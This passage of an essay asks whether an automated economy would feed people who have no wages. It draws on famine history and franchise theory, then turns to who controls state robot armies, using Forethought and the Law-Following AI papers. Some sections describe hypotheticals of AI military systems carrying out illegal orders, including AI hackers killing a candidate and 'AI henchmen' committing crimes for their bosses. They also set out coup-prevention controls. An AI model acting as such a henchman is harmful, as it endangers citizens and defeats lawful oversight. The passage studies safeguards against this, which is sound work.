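Ó Gráda blames the priorities of a government at war. Japan had taken Burma and cut off its rice. The authorities in Delhi planned to send Bengal 370,000 tons from the rest of India over a year, but only 44,000 arrived in the first seven months. When ministers in Delhi and London asked for ships to bring grain, the war cabinet offered no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September it decided it could not divert ships before the next Indian harvest.

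In Bengal, unlike in Ireland, the state readily overrode property rights. It seized rice from mills and warehouses around Calcutta, and it requisitioned and destroyed boats to keep Japanese troops from using them, which ruined many fishermen and boatmen. Much of the seized rice went to what officials called "priority classes" in Calcutta, where up to a million workers produced more than half of India's war goods. The government overrode owners to feed the people whose work it needed, but did much less for rural labourers, whose work it could do without.

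Property law continued to work as usual for the rural poor. Ó Gráda reports that Bengalis made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and that nearly 23% of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. Land prices did not keep up with rice prices, so the sale of a field bought less food than before. People who lose their wages to machines could similarly sell their shares and then their houses, leaving ownership more concentrated after the crisis than before.

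Step 5 is therefore false as a claim about all states, but it is more plausible for democracies with a free press. Ó Gráda recounts Sen's argument that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press reports them and voters punish governments that ignore them. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found support for this in India after independence, where states with more newspaper readers and more electoral competition gave more generous disaster relief. Few of the Irish who starved could vote. Bengal had an elected provincial government, but the ministers who controlled the ships answered to voters in Britain, and wartime censors kept much of the news from them.

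### What it would cost to prevent starvation

The United States had about 342 million people in 2025 and was producing about $31 trillion a year by the end of that year. Giving each person $5,000 a year would cost about $1.7 trillion, or about 5.5% of that output. If automation made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take about 0.55% of it. The first row of the table uses the 2025 figures.

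An American adult can eat on $5,000 a year, but in most cities that would not also cover rent. The second row therefore uses the 2025 federal poverty guideline for a person living alone, $15,650.

| Payment per person | Total cost | Share of a $31 trillion economy | Share of one ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.7 trillion | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| $15,650 | $5.4 trillion | 17% | 1.7% |

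The smaller sum is close to what the United States already spends on Social Security, its public pension system. The table also overstates the cost, because its figures include payments to everybody, including the owners.

In an economy ten times larger, things that machines cannot make more of, such as land, might cost much more. A solar panel captures about 20% of the sunlight that falls on it, while a wheat field stores well under 1% as food. If machines could turn electricity into almost anything, their owners might outbid farmers for flat, sunny land, and the $5,000 would then no longer buy a year's food.

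Suppose $1,500 of the $5,000 pays for land and energy, and automation makes everything else almost free. If land and energy become ten times more expensive while the economy grows tenfold, each person needs about $15,000 a year, or $5.1 trillion in total, which is 1.7% of the larger economy. If they become a hundred times more expensive with the same growth, each person needs $150,000 and the total is 17% of the economy. So the cost becomes a serious burden only if land and energy prices rise much faster than the economy grows. But a person with no payments and no wage would struggle to afford land and energy long before prices rose that far.

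A government could reserve enough farmland to feed everyone instead of buying food at whatever price the machines' owners set. This would limit what owners may do with their land, but the amount reserved would stay about the same however rich they became, because people don't eat more when land becomes more expensive.

A rich automated state could almost certainly afford to feed its people. Whether it would do so depends more on its motives than on the cost, since Britain could have afforded to do much more for Ireland during the Great Famine than it did.

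### Why elites have shared before

Governments may feed people because those people vote or might revolt, because they need them as workers or soldiers, or because letting them starve seems wrong. These motives are hard to tell apart, since a minister who introduces a pension with the next election in mind may still defend it as a matter of justice.

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled European parliaments gave the vote to poorer men, who predictably used it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that the rich did this mainly because they feared a revolt in which they would lose everything.

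In their model a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can organise a revolution in a dangerous year but not in a quiet one, and each year has a probability *q* of being dangerous. A revolution always succeeds and the elite lose everything, but only a share *μ* of the economy survives. The elite can prevent a revolution by paying transfers that year or by extending the vote, after which the poor set taxes permanently. Taxes cannot go above a certain rate, because people would move their capital into home production that the state cannot tax.

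Suppose nine poor people earn 10 each and one rich person earns 110, so total income is 200. The highest workable tax is 50%, shared out equally, and a revolution leaves 60% of the economy. Each poor person's yearly income is then:

With no transfers: 10

After a revolution: 0.6 × 200/9 = 13.3

With the vote: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15

In a dangerous year the poor will revolt unless the elite offer something worth at least 13.3 a year. One year's transfers could raise their income to 15, but they know that it will drop back to 10 when the danger passes. If they value next year's income at 90% of this year's, temporary transfers satisfy them only when

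15 − 0.9(1 − *q*) × 5 ≥ 13.3

This requires *q* to be at least about 63%. When dangerous years are rarer than that, the poor do not trust the elite to keep paying, and only the vote will prevent a revolution. A well-organised working class may therefore get welfare payments instead of votes, because the elite know it will threaten them again next year. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy.

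Some politicians openly gave this reason. Earl Grey introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, the year after riots across southern England, and told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany led to reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

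Governments have even redistributed property. After the Second World War, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter, when both feared that communists would win over the peasants. These land reforms are the best evidence for the second assumption in step 5, that a government facing revolt would rather change the terms of ownership than fight.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for the wider franchise: the elite's values changed, one party wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform to gain power for itself. They accept that all three played some part, and that changing values did more to win votes for women. But they think fear mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If they are right, the Irish starved partly because they frightened the government less than English rioters had.

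### Protests against budget cuts

In Europe, unrest has tended to be more common when governments cut public spending. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, used New York Times reports to count riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events a year when government spending rose. The average was 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3% of national income, and about 4 when they cut it by 5% or more. Tax rises had little effect on unrest.

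Recessions could cause both budget cuts and riots. To allow for this, Ponticelli and Voth looked only at the part of each country's cuts that could be predicted from its neighbours' budgets the year before, since governments tend to copy their neighbours. They found that a cut of 2.5% of national income led to 1.7 more incidents of unrest per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the simple correlation. They think the simple figure may be too low because governments avoid cutting when they expect trouble. The two estimates differ tenfold, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but their explanation fits the idea that fear of unrest restrains governments.

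This evidence for step 5 is weaker than it looks. Most of the events were demonstrations, riots and strikes. Attempted revolutions happened about once every 18 years in an average country, and cuts seldom made governments lose the next election. The link between cuts and unrest also appeared only in democracies. People in dictatorships may have been too afraid to protest, and a government with robot police could make its people at least as afraid.

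Still, if spending cuts lead to protests and tax rises mostly don't, a government that wants to avoid unrest has a reason to tax owners and pay everyone else. But owners with their own robots might respond to tax rises differently from twentieth-century taxpayers.

### When machines replace workers and soldiers

Calcutta's munitions workers were fed because their work was needed. Automation removes that motive, since a government that runs its factories and army with machines loses little work and no fighting strength when people go hungry.

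Its effect on the fear of revolt is less obvious. In the example above, poor people who earned 10 each would revolt only if more than 45% of the economy survived. Suppose automation cuts their income to 1 and gives the difference to the rich person. They would now revolt if more than 4.5% survived. People that poor would accept terrible odds, so robots would have to make revolt almost hopeless to deter them. If they did, the elite in the model would give the poor nothing, since they share only when revolution threatens.

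Real rebels might also win concessions by sabotage, without winning a war. Automated farms depend on long power lines, pipes and roads, and a few thousand people who know the countryside could damage these faster than guards could repair them. Sabotage would be harder if machines watched everyone all the time.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a worst case, which he does not claim is likely, where the fear of revolt fades along with the need for workers. He argues that rich people have always depended on others. A feudal lord could oppress his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he dealt daily with a steward, a blacksmith and a butler. Twentieth-century elites paid for schools and hospitals partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. In his worst case, AI and robots can do all of this work, so elites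 have no material interest in whether other people are healthy or even alive, and no incentive to support a basic income.

Carvalho adds that the same technology makes protest easier to suppress. He cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. He also expects AI entertainment to keep many people at home in virtual worlds.

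Governments might then struggle to raise money as well. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers and buys food, and the state taxes each of these transactions. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow their food and clean their house. The family would buy and sell almost nothing, so the state would have few transactions to tax.

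Governments know how to tax a family that sells nothing, because they have taxed land and buildings for centuries regardless of sales. An inspector could count the family's robots and send a bill, unless the family had guards strong enough to turn him away.

The main reply to Carvalho is that people's votes do not depend on the value of their labour. Most Americans over 65 have no job and are of no use to the army, yet no group gets more from the federal budget. Carvalho reports that poverty among old Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that the growth of Social Security explains the whole improvement. He doubts that the country can afford its welfare state but also thinks that politicians could not dismantle it. If millions of retired people can protect their pensions by voting, a much larger number of unemployed people should be able to do the same.

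The comparison with pensioners is imperfect, because they paid into the system while they worked and most have working relatives who would object if the cheques stopped. Owners of AI companies might also buy enough influence to shape what voters hear and which candidates they can choose. But even if the owners could buy most politicians, they would be spending heavily to avoid a payment of about half a per cent of national income in an automated economy ten times larger than today's.

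A harder objection to answer is that elections need somebody to enforce them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, because it is hard to shut people out once they have formed parties. They acknowledge that coups happen but leave them to another paper. If the rich accepted elections because they feared revolt, they might stop accepting them once that fear had gone. A president who lost an election could also ignore the result if the police and army were machines that obeyed only him. So people can vote themselves food only if the state's machines obey whoever wins the election.

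Even in a democracy, voters may settle for very little. Sen notes that a free press and a strong opposition help prevent famines but do not guarantee an end to chronic hunger, which kills slowly. A democratic government in an automated economy would probably stop mass starvation, but it might still leave most people poor amid great wealth.

Moral concern can lead people to help the starving even when no election or riot forces them to, and the same concern provides more help as helping gets cheaper. Carvalho fears that owners will live so far apart from everyone else that they stop caring. The Irish famine gives this fear some support. British donors gave generously early in 1847, but by that autumn many had lost patience with a distant island that always seemed to need more.

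### Taking food in an emergency

Western thinkers who defended private property often held that a starving person's need overrides it. Thomas Aquinas taught in the *Summa Theologiae* (about 1265 to 1274) that human law divides up property, but that God made material things to meet everyone's needs, so the rich owe their excess to the poor. He thought that a person in urgent and obvious need, with no other remedy, may take another's goods openly or in secret, and that this is not really theft.

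John Locke, whom libertarians often cite in defence of property, argued in his *First Treatise of Government* (1689) that even a man who owned the whole world had no right to use hunger to make others obey him. He was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had argued that God gave the whole world to Adam and that kings inherited Adam's authority. Locke held that a needy person with no other way to survive has a right to enough of another's surplus to keep him from extreme want. He called this a duty of charity, although people don't usually have a right to charity. Locke's imaginary owner of the world is closer to the owner of a fully automated economy than to any landlord of Locke's time.

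The American philosopher Robert Nozick was hostile to redistribution, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he accepted one limit on property. People may claim unowned things only if this leaves others no worse off than if those things had stayed free for all to use. A man who owns a desert waterhole may not charge what he likes if every other waterhole dries up. But a chemist who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because without him nobody would have had it.

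Robots resemble the drug in Nozick's example because somebody invented and built them, but the land they farm and the metals inside them resemble his waterhole. Under his rule, unemployed people would have no claim to a share of what the robots make, but they could complain if robots kept them off all the land where they might have grown food. Owners would owe them at least as good a life as they could have had by farming unowned land. Nozick thought that functioning markets would nearly always meet this low standard, but they might not if nobody would pay for human labour.

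Courts have been less sympathetic than philosophers to hungry people who take food. In 1932 unemployed people in Anacortes, Washington, asked the Red Cross for more flour. When it refused, they marched to a grocery store and took food. The state's supreme court upheld convictions in *State v. Moe* (1933), holding that economic necessity was no defence. But in 2016 Italy's highest criminal court held that a homeless man who had taken about €4 worth of cheese and sausages from a supermarket had committed no crime, because he took a small amount of food to meet an immediate need.

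The Italian court could excuse him only because he had managed to pick up the food. A robot at the supermarket door could have kept him out without injuring him, and its owner would probably have broken no law. If such robots were common, a right to take food in an emergency would be worth very little unless the government also gave hungry people another way to get food.

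## Who would control the state's own robots

If governments suppress private robot armies, as step 3 of the argument predicts, the strongest robots in the country will belong to the state. A president whose soldiers and farm workers are all machines might then refuse to share food, just as a private owner with an army might, and he would have no larger force to fear.

Such a president would not need the owners either. Under step 4, the owners' titles depend on the state, so they are protected only while the people who command the state's robots want to uphold those titles. He could seize the farms and keep running them with the same software. Step 5 depends on the government fearing revolt, and he would have little reason to fear one.

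dr_s raised this problem in the comments on *The benevolence of the butcher*. Suppose the US military builds its own robot army early and ties it to the head of state. The state then joins the companies as one of the big players, dr_s wrote, but most people still aren't among them, and none of the big players needs them. Another commenter added that a tyranny living off natural resources could kill everybody else without much harm to its economy. Forethought makes a milder point, close to Noah Smith's comparison with countries that live off natural resources. A government that lives off revenue from a few very rich AI companies may answer less to its citizens.

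Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was already an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegian governments have always needed Norwegians to serve in the army.

### An army that obeys one person

An elected leader could acquire a private robot army through what Forethought calls a flawed command structure, in which the military's robots all obey one person and put his orders above the law. He wouldn't need the hidden loyalties or secret factories that a private plotter would.

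Military robots could end up obeying a head of state's illegal orders without anyone having planned it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state correctly points out that he is commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. People notice the omission only when he gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

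Today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its actions legal. To prevent a coup, an autonomous robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was lawful. Officers may reasonably object to such a weapon, because a robot that wrongly refuses an order in battle could get people killed. Forethought also warns that a leader could use AI to write legal justifications good enough to persuade the robots.

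*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show what a single illegal order could do. In 2032, President Palmer is losing her re-election campaign to a senator, but would probably beat his running mate. Her AI military advisers can send orders straight down the chain of command, a feature meant to keep her in control if she cannot reach the defence secretary. Through one of these advisers, she orders a team of AI hackers to kill the senator. They take over his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge in Michigan and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A human soldier would have had a legal duty to disobey, but the president can have the order carried out without involving one.

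### When soldiers refuse

Two people in the thread under dr_s's post disagreed about whether machines make such abuses more likely. One feared generals and heads of state more than private owners, and imagined the US military automating over ten years to keep up with other countries. In this scenario, a president fills the security posts with political allies, loses the next election and claims fraud in Maine, and his faction attempts a coup. He wins the civil war that follows because rebels can't fight drones and he needs only a few loyal people to occupy the important places. The commenter thought this unlikely in any given country, but feared it could happen in one or two within about 15 years.

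The other commenter expected AI to make legal control of an army more reliable. Voters already control the military on paper, but they exercise that control through thousands of people who can ignore or delay an order. Machines that do what their designers intended would be less likely to do either. The commenter accepted that the threat of revolution now helps keep governments in check, and that formal checks would have to become stronger to replace it.

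Each has some historical support. In August 1991 hardliners who had detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the leadership replaced him and sent his army in. Human soldiers have also carried out many coups. Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010.

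An army of reliable machines could have refused to join those coups if its rules required it to, but any gap in the rules would carry over to the machines. Few countries have had to specify in advance which of two rival presidents the army obeys. Human generals can wait to see which one the public accepts, while robots would need an instruction for that situation, even if it were to do nothing.

*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 LessWrong post, prompted a similar argument about obedience. The novelist Daniel Suarez had warned in a talk that autonomous combat drones threaten democracy, and the post added that drones, unlike soldiers, will never mutiny against a tyrant. One reader replied that soldiers also torture and rape without orders, which a drone would not decide to do. The reader added that a permanent log can record a drone's orders and the main steps in its decisions, and so preferred demanding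 accountable drone warfare to opposing drones. Another reader answered that soldiers commit such crimes mostly against people they see as the enemy, and find it much harder to treat their own countrymen that way.

Logs are useful only if someone outside the chain of command can read them in time, because after a successful coup the new ruler controls them. Forethought suggests having AI systems alert several independent people as soon as anyone asks them for help with a coup, which gives those people a chance to act while they still have some power.

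### Three ways to hold robotic force

A country could keep all its armed robots under state control and divide command of them. It could do the same but license small guard machines for private sites. Or it could let many private owners hold robots powerful enough to resist the government.

A state monopoly on robot armies does most to prevent fighting inside the country, because private owners have no armies to use against tax collectors or each other. Dividing command of the state's robots is meant to protect everyone from the state itself. Forethought describes two ways to do this. Lower-ranking human officers could each control a small group of robots, so that a general would have to go through them to command a large force. Alternatively, large groups could act together, but only after several people had approved the order. Separate groups make a civil war more likely, because officers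 could take their robots to different sides. Joint approval avoids that problem, but the robots may be unable to act while the approvers disagree.

Licensed guard machines would spare the government from posting its own robots at every farm and clinic. They could protect a shopkeeper from burglars, and perhaps from a local official who sends thugs to collect a bribe. They could not stop an army, but a state with no robots inside most buildings would have to send some in before seizing the contents, which would make a mass seizure slower and harder to hide. The licence would have to limit the total number of guards under one controller, not just the number at each site. The guards would mostly be a disadvantage for people without property, because they could keep a hungry person away from food.

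Some people would prefer to spread force much more widely. *Near-Term Risk* describes Suarez's novel *Daemon*, in which people with 3D printers could make weapons comparable to their government's and so keep it in check. In a 2008 chapter that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, the economist Bryan Caplan recommended "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government". He was writing about new technology in general, not robot armies, but his principle is attractive when applied to robots because it would make them harder to seize. A would-be dictator would have to defeat thousands of owners, rather than capture one headquarters or steal one password, and could not be sure that the owners would stay out of each other's fights.

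Whether they would join forces matters more than how many robots they have. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of this during the First World War. If each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, and all the fighters are equally good, a force of *A* that destroys a force of *B* has this many left:

√(*A*² − *B*²)

Suppose a government has 10,000 robots and 100 private owners have 1,000 each, or 100,000 altogether. If the government attacks one owner, it wins and has √(10,000² − 1,000²), or about 9,950, left. If the owners don't help each other, it can beat 99 of them one at a time and still have 1,000 robots, as many as the last owner has. If all 100 owners fight together from the start, they destroy the government's force and lose only about 500 robots.

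Lanchester's model describes aimed fire in the open, and owners behind good walls would do better than it predicts. But a commenter on *Near-Term Risk* doubted that defensive drones would have any lasting advantage, since the attacker could use drones too. If numbers decide the outcome, private owners are safe from the government only when they can act as one army, and they could also use that army against everyone else.

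Dividing armed robots among private owners would still leave most citizens without any, because most people in the automated economy own very little. Someone without robots would have to rely on a neighbour who had some. Lebanon had several private militias, tied to its religious communities and parties, when civil war began in 1975. The next year its army broke apart as soldiers joined different sides.

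| Arrangement | Danger to citizens | Danger to owners | Danger of civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly, divided command | High if one faction captures the command | High in the same case | Low with joint approval, higher with separate groups |
| The same, plus small licensed guards | Much the same, and guards can shut people out | Slightly lower, mainly from thieves and local officials | Low if licences limit each controller's total |
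| Force spread among many owners | High for anyone without robots | High for small owners, lower for the largest | High |

Licensed guards under a divided state command seem the best of these arrangements, but mostly for owners. If one person gained control of the robot army, neither the owners nor the citizens outside their property would be safe.

### Making one person's order insufficient

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Joint approval is one way to achieve this, and its strength depends on how many people must agree. Suppose five officials oversee the robots, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to help with a coup. Each also has a 10% chance of being unreachable, or wrongly refusing, when the country needs the robots for its defence.

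If three of the five must approve, the chance that enough of them would back a coup is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or a little under 1%. Requiring more approvals makes a coup less likely, but also makes it more likely that a necessary order will fail.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough officials would back a coup | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One commander alone | 10% | 10% |
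| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials works better than a single commander in both columns, and Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for larger changes of plan. However, the percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the officials decide independently. If the president appoints five friends, they may all approve together, and the outcome again depends on his character. The legislature, the courts and the opposition could each choose some of the officials, but he might still use a war to demand emergency control.

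dr_s's proposal to give every citizen part of a cryptographic key is a much larger version of joint approval. dr_s wanted thousands or millions of people to be able to block the machines together, without letting any one person freeze the country. An army could not put each order to a national vote in the middle of a war, but citizens might use such keys once a year to renew or withdraw its general authority.

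Forethought also suggests a simple remote off-switch that works even if a robot's AI doesn't. It would help if robots attacked the government, but whoever held it could disarm the country. That might be all a plotter with a few hundred soldiers of his own needed to seize power, so control of the switch needs to be divided too.

The firmest rule Forethought considers would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human troops would put down a human insurrection, while robots fought abroad or against invaders. Soldiers could then still refuse orders in the situation where refusal matters most. Forethought calls the idea speculative and expects dangerous edge cases. For example, a president might call protesters foreign agents, and the robots would need some way to judge whether he was right.

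### Suppliers and legislatures

Buying robots from several companies limits the reach of a hidden loyalty, but Forethought notes that this fails if the companies all use the same developer's AI to design or pilot their robots, since that developer could have compromised every brand. Using several suppliers also does little against a flawed command structure, such as one in which the president lawfully commands all the robots and they put his orders above the law.

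A supplier might refuse to provide robots without legal limits. Forethought values contract terms because a government cannot change them on its own. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed how hard a government may push back, and a company that expects to lose its military business, or worse, may drop its conditions.

Forethought wants legislators from all the major parties to know what the government's AI systems can do and what rules their developers trained them to follow. Legislators would also need technical staff and independent auditors, since few could judge this information themselves. Even well-informed legislators can fail to act if the ruling party has a majority and protects its leader.

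Automation also weakens a legislature's oldest way of controlling an army, which is through funding. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who ignored Congress would eventually be unable to pay his soldiers. Robots that the army already owns need only electricity and spare parts. To replace the lost control, a legislature could use the same kind of expiring code that might restrain privately owned robots, and vote each year on whether to renew it. A ruler's engineers would find the code harder to remove if the robots' makers had built the check into the hardware.

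### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues, who are legal scholars, want governments to use AI agents built to serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman". It will commit a crime whenever it expects its boss to get away with it.

Human officials obey the law partly because they fear prison and lawsuits. To show what happens without such incentives, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. A human warden who deceives the staff into withholding it violates the prisoner's constitutional rights, and the prisoner can sue him. If an AI system running the prison does the same, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute applies only to a "person", the state may be immune, and the staff did not know they were doing anything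 wrong.

O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado considers this their central innovation. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

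Fear of punishment cannot make a machine obey a legal duty, so the main protection has to come before deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent should have to reach a minimum score on tests of whether it obeys the law before it can work in a sensitive government post. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want those tests to cover how the agent responds to instructions to break the law. Designers might also make AI chips that run only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to use those chips.

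A robot could pass the test and still help with a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will follow any set of rules, and that current training methods often fail. An official could also change the robot's software after the test. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from the numbers that determine its behaviour, and storing copies in several places. A mismatch would reveal that the model had been altered, but someone would still have to stop the robot.

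An honest, unaltered robot might lack the information it needs to refuse. Suppose a plotter orders one group of robots to close a road, another to guard a television station and a third to escort some legislators home. Each order could be legal on an ordinary day. Only someone who saw all three would recognise a coup, so Forethought wants people to review patterns of orders as well as individual ones.

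The tests will also take time. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this delay perhaps the strongest objection to their proposal, because a government that waits for law-following agents may fall behind countries that use henchmen. They still prefer their proposal to banning AI from government altogether, partly because officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise the AI that companies build.

### Who decides what is lawful

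A robot that follows the law still needs a way to determine what the law is, even in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about it.

The Insurrection Act allows an American president to use troops at home when he "considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made ordinary enforcement of federal law impracticable. A president who has lost an election could declare that protesters are obstructing the law and send robots to seize the ballots. The workshop report from Lawfare asks whether a law-following machine should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. A robot that follows the wording might obey, since the Act leaves the judgement to the president, while one that follows the purpose might refuse because Congress did not pass the Act to keep a defeated president in office.

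A robot could judge whether an act is legal by reasoning for itself or by predicting what a court would decide, but neither approach is safe for every robot in the country to adopt on its own authority. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a machine reasoning for itself could reach a radical legal conclusion and act on it. They find prediction more appealing. The machine would have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, because neither would make the act legal. But some rules that bind a president almost never come before a court, so the machine would have little basis for predicting how a court would apply them.

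The president could also claim the right to decide what the law requires of the army's robots. He can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, which would include the robots, though he usually leaves this to the Justice Department. Robots required to follow his interpretation would offer little protection against him, but if Congress allowed them to disregard it, Congress would arguably be taking away part of his constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

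Giving judges the final say would create another powerful office. If every robot followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change the behaviour of an entire army in an afternoon, and politicians would have a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to three district judges chosen at random from around the country. That would make it harder to pick or threaten the judges in advance, but they might not meet in time to stop a coup.

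The robots would need a rule for what to do while the authorities disagreed. They could stay in their barracks, but this might favour whoever already occupied the presidential palace, and a foreign enemy could take advantage of the pause. Rules that need little interpretation would help. For example, the US Constitution ends a president's term at noon on 20 January, so a robot could use a clock to determine when to stop obeying a president whose term had ended, without deciding who won the election.

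Even a robot that always interpreted the law correctly would protect people only from illegal orders. The soldiers who escorted grain past the hungry in Ireland were acting lawfully, and law-following robots would have done the same unless Parliament had first given starving people a legal right to some of the grain.
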